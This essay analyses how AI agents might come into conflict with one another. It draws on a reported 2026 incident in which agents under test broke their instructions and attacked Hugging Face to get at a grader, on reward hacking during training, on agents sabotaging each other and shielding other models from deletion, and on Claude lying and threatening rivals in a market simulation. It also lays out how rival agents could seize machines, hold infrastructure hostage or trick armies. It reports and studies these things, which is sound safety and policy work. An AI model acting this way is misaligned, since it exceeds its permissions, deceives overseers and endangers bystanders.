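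This is very different from the sabotage in Anthropic's test, probably in large part because the agents' goals were different. A general method for deceiving the grader would have helped nearly every agent on the board, whereas each success in the code fight set back two other agents. The behaviour of the 700 agents is good evidence that AI systems can organise quickly when their interests coincide, but it doesn't show much about what the same agents would do if only one of them could pass the test.

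METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them joined it. It also used an AI system to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. The system classified 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Loyalty to fellow agents therefore seems to have mattered less than the tasks OpenAI had given them, though METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

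Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it judged that doing so would be manipulative. None of the agents alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it.

A weakness of these findings is that the three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. METR caught several errors in their analysis and can't rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, but METR says the removals didn't affect its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise.

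### Rogue agents or obedient ones

Sceptics think it is a mistake to call the agents in the incident rogue. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, who says the agents did exactly what their developers had trained them to do inside very poorly secured test systems. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of an OpenAI advisory council, calls the attack an example of negligence.

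OpenAI's own investigation supports much of this. During training, its models had sometimes received rewards for cheating. One model, asked to recreate a hidden program, found a way to copy the original and got full credit. Such behaviour became more common as training went on. OpenAI also trains models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to unofficial channels. The company had turned off several safeguards that it uses in its products. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100.

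But the agents broke OpenAI's instructions, which allowed them to use only one specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Misra is probably right about the cause, but training can still produce behaviour that nobody wants, and here it rewarded agents for getting round obstacles.

Whether an agent is rogue or obedient matters less to the risk of AI war than this dispute suggests. An agent that has learned to get around obstacles could attack a rival in its way without having any ambitions of its own. The charge of negligence is more encouraging because, if it is correct, ordinary security could have prevented the attack. But such security would protect the public only if every developer of capable agents used it.

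### Models that protect other models

AI agents may help each other without a shared goal. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that agents used various tactics to stop people from deleting other AI models, even though nobody had told them to and it conflicted with their tasks. The study's lead author, Dawn Song, warns in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* that AI systems monitoring other AI systems might not report them.

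Critics doubt that this is loyalty. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai says the models learn from human writing and humans are protective by default, so he would expect models to be protective too. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks the study makes the models seem too human and that they are "just doing weird things". Yujin Potter, who co-wrote the study, replies that the researchers never claimed the models had a real motive to protect each other and that "peer-preservation" is only a name for the result.

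If the result holds up, it supports the view that AI systems would side with each other against people. It is hard to reconcile with the code fight, in which copies of the same model stopped each other's processes and locked each other out. Deleting a model may matter more to an agent than interrupting its work, or the models may differ, but neither study compared the two situations.

Another objection is that the models may have known they were in a simulation. Anthropic has found that its models can recognise tests, and a model might be more aggressive in a test because nothing is at stake, or less aggressive because someone is watching. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test and thought constantly about how to pass it, and many of them recognised that Hugging Face was a real company outside the test. An agent's belief that it is being tested may therefore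 give bystanders little protection.

### Language models as rival states

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave in or withdrew. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

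Five older models also escalated in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Rivera and colleagues had each model play eight imaginary countries at once. The escalation was hard to predict, and some runs that started without a conflict turned into arms races. In rare cases, a country used nuclear weapons.

Such games are better evidence about how models reason in a crisis than about what they would do with real weapons. A model that "launches" a missile in a game loses nothing, and it may be continuing the kind of story people tell about nuclear crises. Payne's results are still evidence against the hope that more capable models will reliably see the value of backing down. The Mythos 5 agents backed down almost every time, but they lost little by stopping and could hand the dispute to a human, while a model playing a head of state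 has nobody above it to ask.

### Copies, strangers and training

Most of these experiments and incidents involved copies of the same model. All three agents in each code fight were identical, and one research model ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Copies may find it easier to reach a truce, since each can guess how the other will respond. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, possibly because the agents were so alike. Agents from competing developers would lack this advantage, so the 98 per cent rate may overstate how often Mythos 5 would reach a truce with another developer's model.

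Copies also tend to fail together. Anderson argues that when one copy starts to misbehave, others in the same situation are likely to do the same, even if none of them has a lasting hostile goal. He concludes that developers should watch for sudden changes by large groups of agents. For the same reason, the 64 per cent chance of at least one failure in 50 disputes is only a rough guide. A new situation that confused one agent could confuse all of them, and many fights might break out on the same day after a long period without any.

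Training can quickly make a model more or less aggressive. Anderson reports that in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this to training for business tasks and training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. But agents running Opus 4.8 still sabotaged each other in the code fight before they settled, so good conduct in a simulated market doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere.

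Developers can make agents less likely to fight, but they may not always want to. A business wants an agent that competitors can't cheat or bully, and an army has even more reason to want one. If an agent that readily backs down meets one that never does, the first agent's owner will lose, and may then ask for a model that is less willing to back down.

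## How the fighting would be carried on and how states could be drawn in

The agents in Anthropic's test fought over one program, and each already had enough access to lock the others out. Rival agents outside a laboratory would first have to gain that access, along with everything else they need to keep working. Most of what they need belongs to others, so even a small fight could involve companies and governments that have no part in the dispute.

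### What the agents would fight over

An agent stops working if it loses the machines it runs on, and those machines need electricity and a network connection. It also needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that computer systems accept as proof of identity. Money can buy most of these, and human helpers can do what software can't, such as replace a broken part.

| What an agent needs | How a rival could take it or deny it | Who else depends on it |
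| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines | Take control of them or make them unusable | Other customers of the data centre |
| Electricity | Cut the supply to a building or a district | Homes, hospitals and water pumps on the same lines |
| Network access | Overload or cut the connection | Everyone who uses the same carrier |
| Credentials | Steal them or get them cancelled | The people and firms they belong to |
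| Money | Empty or freeze the accounts | Banks and their customers |
| Human helpers | Bribe, deceive or expose them | Their employers and colleagues |

Intrusion, or entering a computer system without permission, would probably come first, because one success can give an agent machines, credentials and money at once. A denial-of-service attack doesn't require entry, since it works by sending the target so much traffic that the target can't serve anyone else. An agent seeking more compute would try to capture machines rather than break them, so a fight over machines that both sides intend to use should do less damage than one in which each side only tries to weaken the other.

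Physical force is harder for an agent to obtain. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that an armed robot needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so one that escapes human control can do only limited harm before it runs out. They compare such an escape to an industrial accident. Software can copy itself and attack again without resupply.

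An agent without robots might still get a human army to attack its rival, for instance by faking evidence that the rival's data centre is part of an enemy's war effort. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a young AI system that is short of time to choose crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war, because these take less computation to plan. Tricking an army into attacking is the most speculative way of fighting, since the agent would have to deceive many people whose job is to check such evidence.

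### How the fighting would harm bystanders

Turchin and Denkenberger expect some of the harm to be collateral damage, because the agents' hardware stands where people live and weapons such as self-spreading software can reach neutral countries. They also think agents at war would hide and spread over many machines, so their enemies couldn't attack them precisely. Human fighters who hide in cities also prevent precise attacks, which offsets part of what armies gain from more accurate weapons.

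An agent might also destroy something to keep it from a rival. When Iraqi forces left Kuwait in 1991, they set fire to more than 600 oil wells. An agent that is about to lose a data centre, and has copies of itself elsewhere, gives up very little by wrecking the building's power supply first.

Infrastructure can also be held hostage, as in the earlier example of an agent that threatens to shut down a city's power unless its rival gives up compute. Nuclear strategists call an attack "counter-value" when it targets what an enemy cares about, such as its cities, rather than its forces. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine two AI systems that both value human life, each threatening to make people suffer unless the other switches itself off.

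A measure that prevents one of these harms may do nothing about another. If developers built their data centres far from towns, stray attacks would hurt fewer people, but an agent looking for a hostage would still choose a target because people depend on it.

### Malware that attacked other malware

Programs have attacked one another on other people's computers for more than twenty years. In August 2003 Blaster, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A week later an unknown author released Welchia, a second worm that entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and downloaded Microsoft's fix. But Welchia sent out so many test signals in search of new machines that it clogged networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks in August and the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants in September. The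 author had programmed it to delete itself once 2004 began.

The Welchia worm is the closest precedent for a well-meaning AI system that hunts a harmful one. It removed the Blaster worm from many computers, and much of the damage to bystanders came from its search for Blaster.

Two malware writers began a feud early in 2004 through their email worms, Bagle and Netsky. Bagle gave outsiders control of the computers it infected, which made them useful for sending spam. Netsky spread in a similar way but removed Bagle from the computers it reached. The two writers answered each other with new versions, sometimes within hours, and hid insults in the code. One version of Bagle contained the line "wanna start a war?" Every new version sent more infected email to people who knew nothing about the quarrel. In May German police arrested Netsky's author, Sven Jaschan, an 18-year-old student. By then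 he had released another worm, Sasser, which left British coastguard stations without their electronic maps. Bagle's author stayed free, and new versions kept appearing for years.

Criminals later fought over botnets, large groups of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and home routers in 2016. On each device, it shut down competing malware and blocked the route it had used to get in. That October, attackers used Mirai against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and Twitter, Netflix and many other sites were hard to reach for much of the day. Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty to American charges in 2017, but they had already published their code, and others kept using it.

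An official at a Liberian phone company hired Daniel Kaye, a British hacker, to attack a competitor. In November 2016, Kaye tried to enlarge his botnet by infecting more routers. The attempt made routers in Germany fail and caused connection problems for about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers, who had no part in the Liberian dispute. British courts sent Kaye to prison in 2019.

BrickerBot, a program that appeared in 2017, permanently disabled poorly protected devices so that the Mirai botnet and its imitators couldn't use them. Its creator claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices before retiring at the end of that year, though nobody has confirmed the figure.

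People started and steered all these contests, so none was an AI war. But they show that a fight over hijacked machines can harm the owners and many others, even when one side means well. The disruption usually lasted hours or days, and police could sometimes weaken a side by arresting one person. An arrest would not work against an agent that had escaped its principal's control, because the agent could write its own next version.

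### The crash of 2010 and the idea of a flash war

Netsky and Bagle escalated only as fast as people could write new code. Automated systems can react to each other much faster. The best-documented case is the crash on US markets on 6 May 2010. The market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, described the feedback between automated trading systems in a joint report later that year.

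1. An investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price followed the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the trading in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to pass them on.
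3. Few other buyers remained, so the traders' computers sold the contracts to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
4. This raised the volume of trading, so the selling program sold faster, although there was no new demand. Prices fell further and more buyers withdrew.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Some shares had meanwhile traded at one cent, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Economists still disagree about how much the selling program mattered. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to charges that included placing large orders that day that he meant to cancel.

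Suppose two military AI systems each answer an attack with one that is 10 per cent stronger. Each exchange then multiplies the strength of the attacks by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. At one exchange a day, the strength doubles in about four days, which leaves time for the two sides to talk. At one exchange a second, it would grow more than 90,000 times in a minute. The systems would run out of stronger weapons long before that, and before anyone could step in. If each reply were 10 per cent weaker than the attack, the multiplier would be 0.81 and the fighting would die out. Neither side's designers can work out the multiplier unless they know the other side's rule, which is presumably secret.

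In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre compares armies to trading firms. Both hide their algorithms from competitors, so nobody can test beforehand how the systems will behave together. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a "flash-crash-style AI war" and note that nuclear weapons had already cut the possible length of a world war to half an hour. They also worry that an error inside a single military system might cause it to send a wrong command to all its forces or advise its commanders that they must strike now or lose forever.

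But the market recovered within the hour, partly because someone was able to halt trading. Regulators have since added automatic pauses, called circuit breakers, for individual shares. Scharre stresses that war has no referee who can call a time-out. Nor can anyone undo the destruction of a transformer the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade.

In some AI wars, a third party could stop both sides. In the dispute between the freight company and the insurer, the operator of the data centres could have disconnected both agents. No one has that authority over two states. Their governments could agree to build pauses into their systems, but the winning side would give up its advantage by stopping, and each side would have to trust that the other's pause would work.

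Physical force also takes longer to use than software, which can disable a control system in seconds. Ships take days to move, and a government normally has to order them to. A flash war could therefore be over before ministers met, and they would then have to decide how to respond to damage that nobody yet understood.

### Working out who is responsible

Investigators can often find some of the machines an attack came from, and they might identify the model running on them, but from this alone they cannot tell whether anyone ordered the attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although their instructions forbade it, and a foreign government attacked the same way might have suspected a deliberate American operation. If the model's weights are open, identifying the model helps even less, because anyone could have run it.

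Governments often have to act on probabilities. TRT Haber's *Çin bağlantılı hackerların, yapay zeka kullanarak bazı ABD kurumlarına sızmış olabileceği iddiası* cites a New York Times report that unnamed American officials thought hackers linked to China were probably behind recent intrusions into government systems. The intruders had used an AI tool, and the affected systems included sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. The CIA declined to comment and the FBI didn't respond, so the claim rests on those officials.

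When AI agents can act without orders, a government that ordered an attack will claim, as an innocent one would, that its software acted on its own. Suppose the victim is 70 per cent sure that an attack was deliberate. If it retaliates, there is a 30 per cent chance that it is punishing a government for an accident. If it always accepts the excuse, its enemies can order attacks and avoid retaliation by blaming their software.

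Great powers could also be drawn into a war that began between others. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) breaks this route into four factors: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers join them on opposing sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm the situation fail. The paper estimates the direction of AI's effect on such factors but not the size. With invented figures of 60 smaller conflicts a year and 10, 5 and 5 per cent for the other three factors, there would be 0.015 great-power wars a year, or one in about 67 years. When crisis management nearly always works, a modest decline in its success can make such wars much more frequent: if attempts to calm the situation failed 20 per cent of the time instead of 5, there would be one in about 17 years.

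No proxy war during the Cold War led to a war between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues credit this to communication between the powers, decisions that took hours, an understanding of each other's nuclear limits, and patrons' loose control over their proxies. Because that control was loose, a patron could let an incident pass if its opponent could plausibly deny having ordered it. Kempkey and colleagues argue that faster decisions and autonomous weapons weaken these protections, though they acknowledge that AI may also help governments manage crises. Their argument assumes that smaller states and armed groups will get highly capable systems, which may take time.

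### Military cyber agents

States may themselves build the AI systems that fight. Dubber and Lazar use the term military AI cyber agent, or MAICA, for an AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations fully autonomously. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one. In 2025, separate AI tools could already help with nearly every stage of an attack, and the main thing missing was a reliable planner that could combine the tools and decide when to act. The long, organised attacks by agents in 2026 suggest that agents have since become better at this planning.

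Some researchers expect states to aim AI agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening to cut these off gives a state power over its opponents. A state might also want what they call a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off from the internet. This would appeal most to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. Both motives would push governments to deploy these agents before testing them properly.

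Dubber and Lazar think an escaped agent could cause a catastrophe because it could copy itself. Surviving copies or fragments could replace any that defenders destroyed, and they think removing the agent completely could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

One objection is that autonomous systems are fragile and often fail in unfamiliar conditions. The reply is that computer networks are more orderly than a battlefield, since every message follows a known format, and that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that couldn't adapt at all, caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. This reply seems only half convincing, because spreading through a network is easier than choosing the right target in it. But fragility does little to protect bystanders, who may suffer most from an agent that picks the wrong target.

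To the objection that a large model would be hard to move unnoticed, Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without being noticed at the time. They admit that an agent split across distant machines would run slowly and need much engineering, and they guess that such agents are a few years behind current technology. A ban would be difficult to verify because a state can't show inspectors its cyber weapons without making them useless. Code also leaks more easily than uranium. A group known as the Shadow Brokers, for example, published attack tools from the US National Security Agency.

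The paper is about one agent that slips out of control. A dead hand, a system designed to treat silence as a sign of enemy attack, would be more dangerous if AI systems were also fighting each other. If two companies' agents knocked out a country's international connections, the system might retaliate against a state that had done nothing.

### Sabotage of rival AI projects

Governments might also attack each other's AI systems as a matter of policy. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power will let a rival build an AI system that could dominate it, or that the rival might lose control of. Any state that tried would have to expect sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

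"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly serious actions that states could take against a rival's AI project. They begin by spying on it and can then secretly sabotage its training. Next come open cyberattacks, including attacks on the data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants. These are followed by physical attacks on the buildings, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary, and finally by a wider conflict. The paper argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the current situation, since large data centres are hard to hide and impossible to shield from modern missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as building it on the surface.

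To keep sabotage from turning into war, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, put large data centres in remote places and leave ordinary AI services alone. Inspections could show which projects are harmless. An AI inspector might one day examine a data centre and report only whether it complies, to protect the owner's secrets.

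Critics of MAIM include Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. A central difficulty is the analogy with nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike before its rival succeeds. The state therefore has to judge how close its rival is, but a decisive advance may be a better algorithm, which satellites cannot photograph. It risks waiting until its threat is worthless, or striking too early and starting a conflict over a project that posed no danger.

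Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly, because a developer can keep copies of its weights and rent other machines. Suppose each attack delays a project by three months and has a 5 per cent chance of starting a wider conflict. A state that wanted to hold its rival back for a year would need four attacks, with a combined risk of wider conflict of about 19 per cent. The threat of sabotage alone might still persuade states not to race. But Turchin and Denkenberger had already warned that a power falling behind in AI might launch a pre-emptive strike on laboratories, chip factories or even scientists, and a doctrine that made sabotage seem normal could make such a strike more likely.

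The objections weaken MAIM more as a plan for stability than as a prediction, since states may sabotage each other even if it is unwise. In a war between AI systems, the main danger is that a government could mistake an AI agent's attack for sabotage by a state. If one company's agent attacked the power supply of a foreign competitor's data centre, the attack would look just like a step on MAIM's escalation ladder, and the victim's government might respond with the next step.

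### Nuclear command

The worst mistakes would involve nuclear weapons. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at one million deaths across several regions. It concludes that autonomous weapons are unlikely to reach that threshold in the near term, given their cost and how many can be produced, but that the risk is significantly higher when militaries use AI in, around or against nuclear weapons.

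The United States and China agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). This helps with the simplest danger, an AI system launching weapons without a human decision. But people would still base their decisions on warnings and messages that pass through computers. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. Turchin and Denkenberger think such a mistake would be harder to recognise if an AI system had made it.

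An AI war could cause false alarms in a nuclear state without affecting its weapons. If the fighting disabled communications that the state also used to reach its nuclear forces, its leaders might think an enemy was trying to prevent them from retaliating. The attribution problem would be at its worst here, because they would have only minutes to decide who was responsible.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

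In September 2026 the United States and China announced a line of communication for incidents involving AI. The White House called these "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China's State Council called them "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two countries also set up a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. Their summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

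Earlier talks had gone badly. The American delegation that went to Geneva in 2024 included technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks. China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its restrictions on chip exports, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that the two sides had come to discuss different things. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. An analysis by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason to keep talking but says that China has not yet explained publicly what it wants from the dialogue.

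The United States and China were still setting up their direct channel on AI in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models (Report, *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met again that month in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

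No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure may simply follow a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make. The word "major" leaves another gap, because a flash war could begin with small cyber operations that nobody would call major.

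Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, has proposed a similar hotline between China and the West. She argues that if essential services failed in several countries at once, governments might mistake a technical fault for a deliberate attack, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*. The same article reports that neither the United States nor China has announced that the channel between them is working.

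A hotline is most useful when a government really has lost control of an agent and wants help to stop it. Its claim that it never ordered an attack would be more convincing if it also gave the victim technical details that helped remove the agent, because a government that had ordered the attack would be reluctant to ruin its own operation. But a government can report only what its companies have noticed and told it, and a hotline between two governments doesn't cover an agent released by a third country or a private group.

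## How damage would spread through infrastructure

The damage would spread while governments were still trying to establish who had attacked whom. Power stations, phone networks, water pumps, banks and data centres depend on each other, so a failure in one can cascade, stopping others that nobody attacked. Most of the evidence about cascades comes from accidents.

### One city without power

At 10.39 pm on Saturday 5 December 2015, floodwater was about to enter the main substation in Lancaster, a city in north-west England. A substation converts the high voltage of long-distance lines to the lower voltage of local ones, and this one fed the whole city. The operator switched it off to protect the equipment, which cut power to 60,987 customers. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Living without electricity* (2016) describes what followed.

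Lifts, traffic lights, petrol pumps, card terminals and most cash machines stopped immediately, and some upper floors lost their water. The internet failed over most of the city because the roadside cabinets that connect homes to the fibre network run on mains power. Most mobile coverage disappeared within an hour, since some masts had no batteries and the others had batteries that lasted an hour or two. Wired telephones mostly kept working because the exchanges had batteries, but many people owned only cordless handsets, which need mains power.

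On Sunday few people in Lancaster knew what had happened or how long it would last. A local radio station, The Bay, stayed on air with a single phone line. It sent a reporter home to a nearby town that still had power, where she read the news online and phoned it in. The electricity company brought in 75 large generators, some from as far away as Northern Ireland, and reconnected 22,000 customers that day. By 3.30 on Monday afternoon almost everyone had power again. Less than half an hour later, a component that the flood had soaked broke apart, and most of the city lost power again until Tuesday.

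Lancaster recovered within days because the rest of the country still had electricity and could send generators, fuel and crews. In *What happens during a blackout*, written for the German parliament, Petermann, Bradke and colleagues studied a much worse case, a blackout across several federal states that lasts at least two weeks. They expect mobile networks to overload within minutes because so many people make calls. The federal government's networks can run on generators for two or three days. Most petrol stations can't pump fuel, so road traffic falls sharply after the first day.

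Fuel is the weak point in a long blackout. Generators at phone masts depend on tanker deliveries, tankers depend on depots with working pumps, and depots need a phone or network connection to take orders. After the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye, mast generators could run for three to four hours, and fuel often arrived late because of the weather and damage on the ground. According to *Enhancing Resiliency of Integrated Space-Air-Ground-Sea Networks with Renewable Energies* (2024), half of the masts were out of action, for some operators even on the second and third days.

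The number of fuel deliveries needed rises quickly with the size of the blackout. Suppose a region has 600 generators with 12-hour tanks, and one tanker can make ten refills a day. Keeping all the generators running takes 1,200 refills a day, which requires 120 tankers. If the region has only 60, about half the generators will be out of fuel at any moment.

Data centres, which run most cloud computing, are better prepared. The industry standard requires them to store enough fuel for 12 hours. But their fuel reserves don't keep the internet working for everyone else. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, their data centres mostly stayed on, but traffic fell by 33 to 70 per cent at four major internet exchanges, where networks pass data to each other. The disruption also reached networks in Morocco and Angola (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026, *SPARC*).

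### How two networks bring each other down

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how failures spread between two networks, which can be pictured as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station powers one computer and cannot run without it. Random links also connect the stations to one another and the computers to one another.

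1. Some power stations fail, and the computers they supply fail with them.
2. The loss breaks the power network into pieces. Only the largest piece keeps working, and every station outside it stops.
3. The computers that depended on those stations stop too, which breaks up the computer network. Again, only the largest piece survives.
4. The stations that relied on the lost computers now stop, and the process returns to step 2. It ends when a round causes no new failures.

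A single large network keeps a working core if more than 1/*k* of its nodes survive the first failure, where *k* is the average number of links each node (a station or a computer) has within its own network. For two coupled networks, the threshold is 2.4554/*k*. With four links per node, the thresholds are 25 per cent and 61 per cent, so the coupled pair can lose far fewer nodes before it collapses.

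The collapse is also much more sudden. The table uses the model's equations for *k* = 4.

| Nodes that survive the first failure | Still working at the end, one network | Still working at the end, two coupled networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

As more nodes fail, a single network shrinks steadily to nothing, while the coupled pair drops from 37 per cent working to zero when one more node in a hundred fails. If 60 per cent of nodes survive at the start, successive rounds of failure leave 53, 43, 39, 36 and 34 per cent working. The losses shrink after the second round, so an operator who saw only these rounds might wrongly think the cascade was ending.

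Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, nodes with many links, protect a network much less when it is coupled to another. Hubs hold a single network together when nodes fail at random, but in a coupled pair a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does.

### Distance, backups and islands

Many nodes in real infrastructure are more independent than the model assumes. A hospital with a generator, for example, can do without the grid for a while. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in 2010 that the collapse becomes gradual if few enough nodes depend on the other network. The original model also leaves out time, so a phone mast fails at the same moment as its substation, before a repair crew could arrive.

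Another difference is that real networks are laid out in physical space, and their links mostly join neighbours. Later studies of grid-like networks found that they collapse gradually if each node depends on something nearby and abruptly if it depends on something far away. A water pump powered by the nearest substation has a nearby dependency, while one controlled through a data centre in another country has a distant one.

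The model also assumes that every fragment except the largest fails. Fragments of a power grid, called islands, can keep running if they generate about as much electricity as they use. In November 2006, the grid of continental Europe split into three islands. All three kept power after disconnecting some customers, and operators restored the grid within two hours. But Italy blacked out when it separated from the rest of the grid in 2003, and so did the Iberian Peninsula in 2025.

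Shreedhar and colleagues mapped 20,085 European substations and 552 buildings that house internet exchanges, then simulated the loss of the 5 per cent of substations most central to the high-voltage grid. This directly cut power to only 0.1 per cent of the exchanges' sites. Once the grid had split into islands, the figure rose to between 9 and 52 per cent, depending on which islands could keep themselves running. If every site had 12 hours of fuel, no exchange would go offline unless the blackout lasted longer than that. The range is a rough guide because the simulation ignores how electricity flows. The results still suggest that the length of the blackout and whether each island can power itself matter more than the number of sites hit at the start.

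### Attacks and accidents on record

Since 2015, several failures have been large enough to show what happens outside a model.

| Event | Scale | Duration | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on the Ukrainian grid, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | No official total |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Companies in more than 60 countries | Days to weeks | $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike failure, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | Hours to about ten days | $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft |
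| Iberian blackout, 2025 | All of mainland Spain and Portugal | 12 to 16 hours | €1.6 billion for Spain |
| American outages, November 2026 | Over 80 per cent of one group of Microsoft servers; 12,462 flights in one day | More than 24 hours at Microsoft | No official total |

In December 2015, attackers took control of computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and switched off the power. It was the first known blackout caused by a cyberattack. The attackers also erased some of the companies' computers, damaged the equipment that lets operators control substations remotely, and tied up a call centre so that customers couldn't report the outage. Crews drove to the substations and turned the power back on by hand. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack.

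In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and within hours reached companies far from Ukraine. The United States and Britain attributed it to the Russian military. The Danish shipping firm Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, which took ten days. Maersk had also lost nearly every copy of the system that controls who can log in. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected that office before the malware arrived. The White House put the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

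The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 happened without an attack. The company, which sells security software, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later, by which time 8.5 million machines were crashing. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but airlines, hospitals and banks owned many of them. The disruption also reached news outlets and government offices, according to ABC News. Withdrawing the update didn't fix machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time.

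Several American systems failed within a week in November 2026. At Microsoft, a group of gateway servers had already lost about 14 per cent of its capacity when a routine change sent it extra traffic. The extra traffic exposed a software defect unnoticed since July, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). As servers froze, the system moved their traffic to the others, which then froze too. More than 80 per cent had stopped responding within two hours, according to Kiến Thức's *Ba sự cố liên tiếp làm rung chuyển hạ tầng số Mỹ* (2026).

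Moving the traffic made things worse because it added load to the servers that were still working. Suppose 100 servers each run at 80 per cent of capacity. If 14 fail, the others must run at 93 per cent. If seven more fail, the remaining 79 would need to run at 101 per cent, so all of them would be overloaded.

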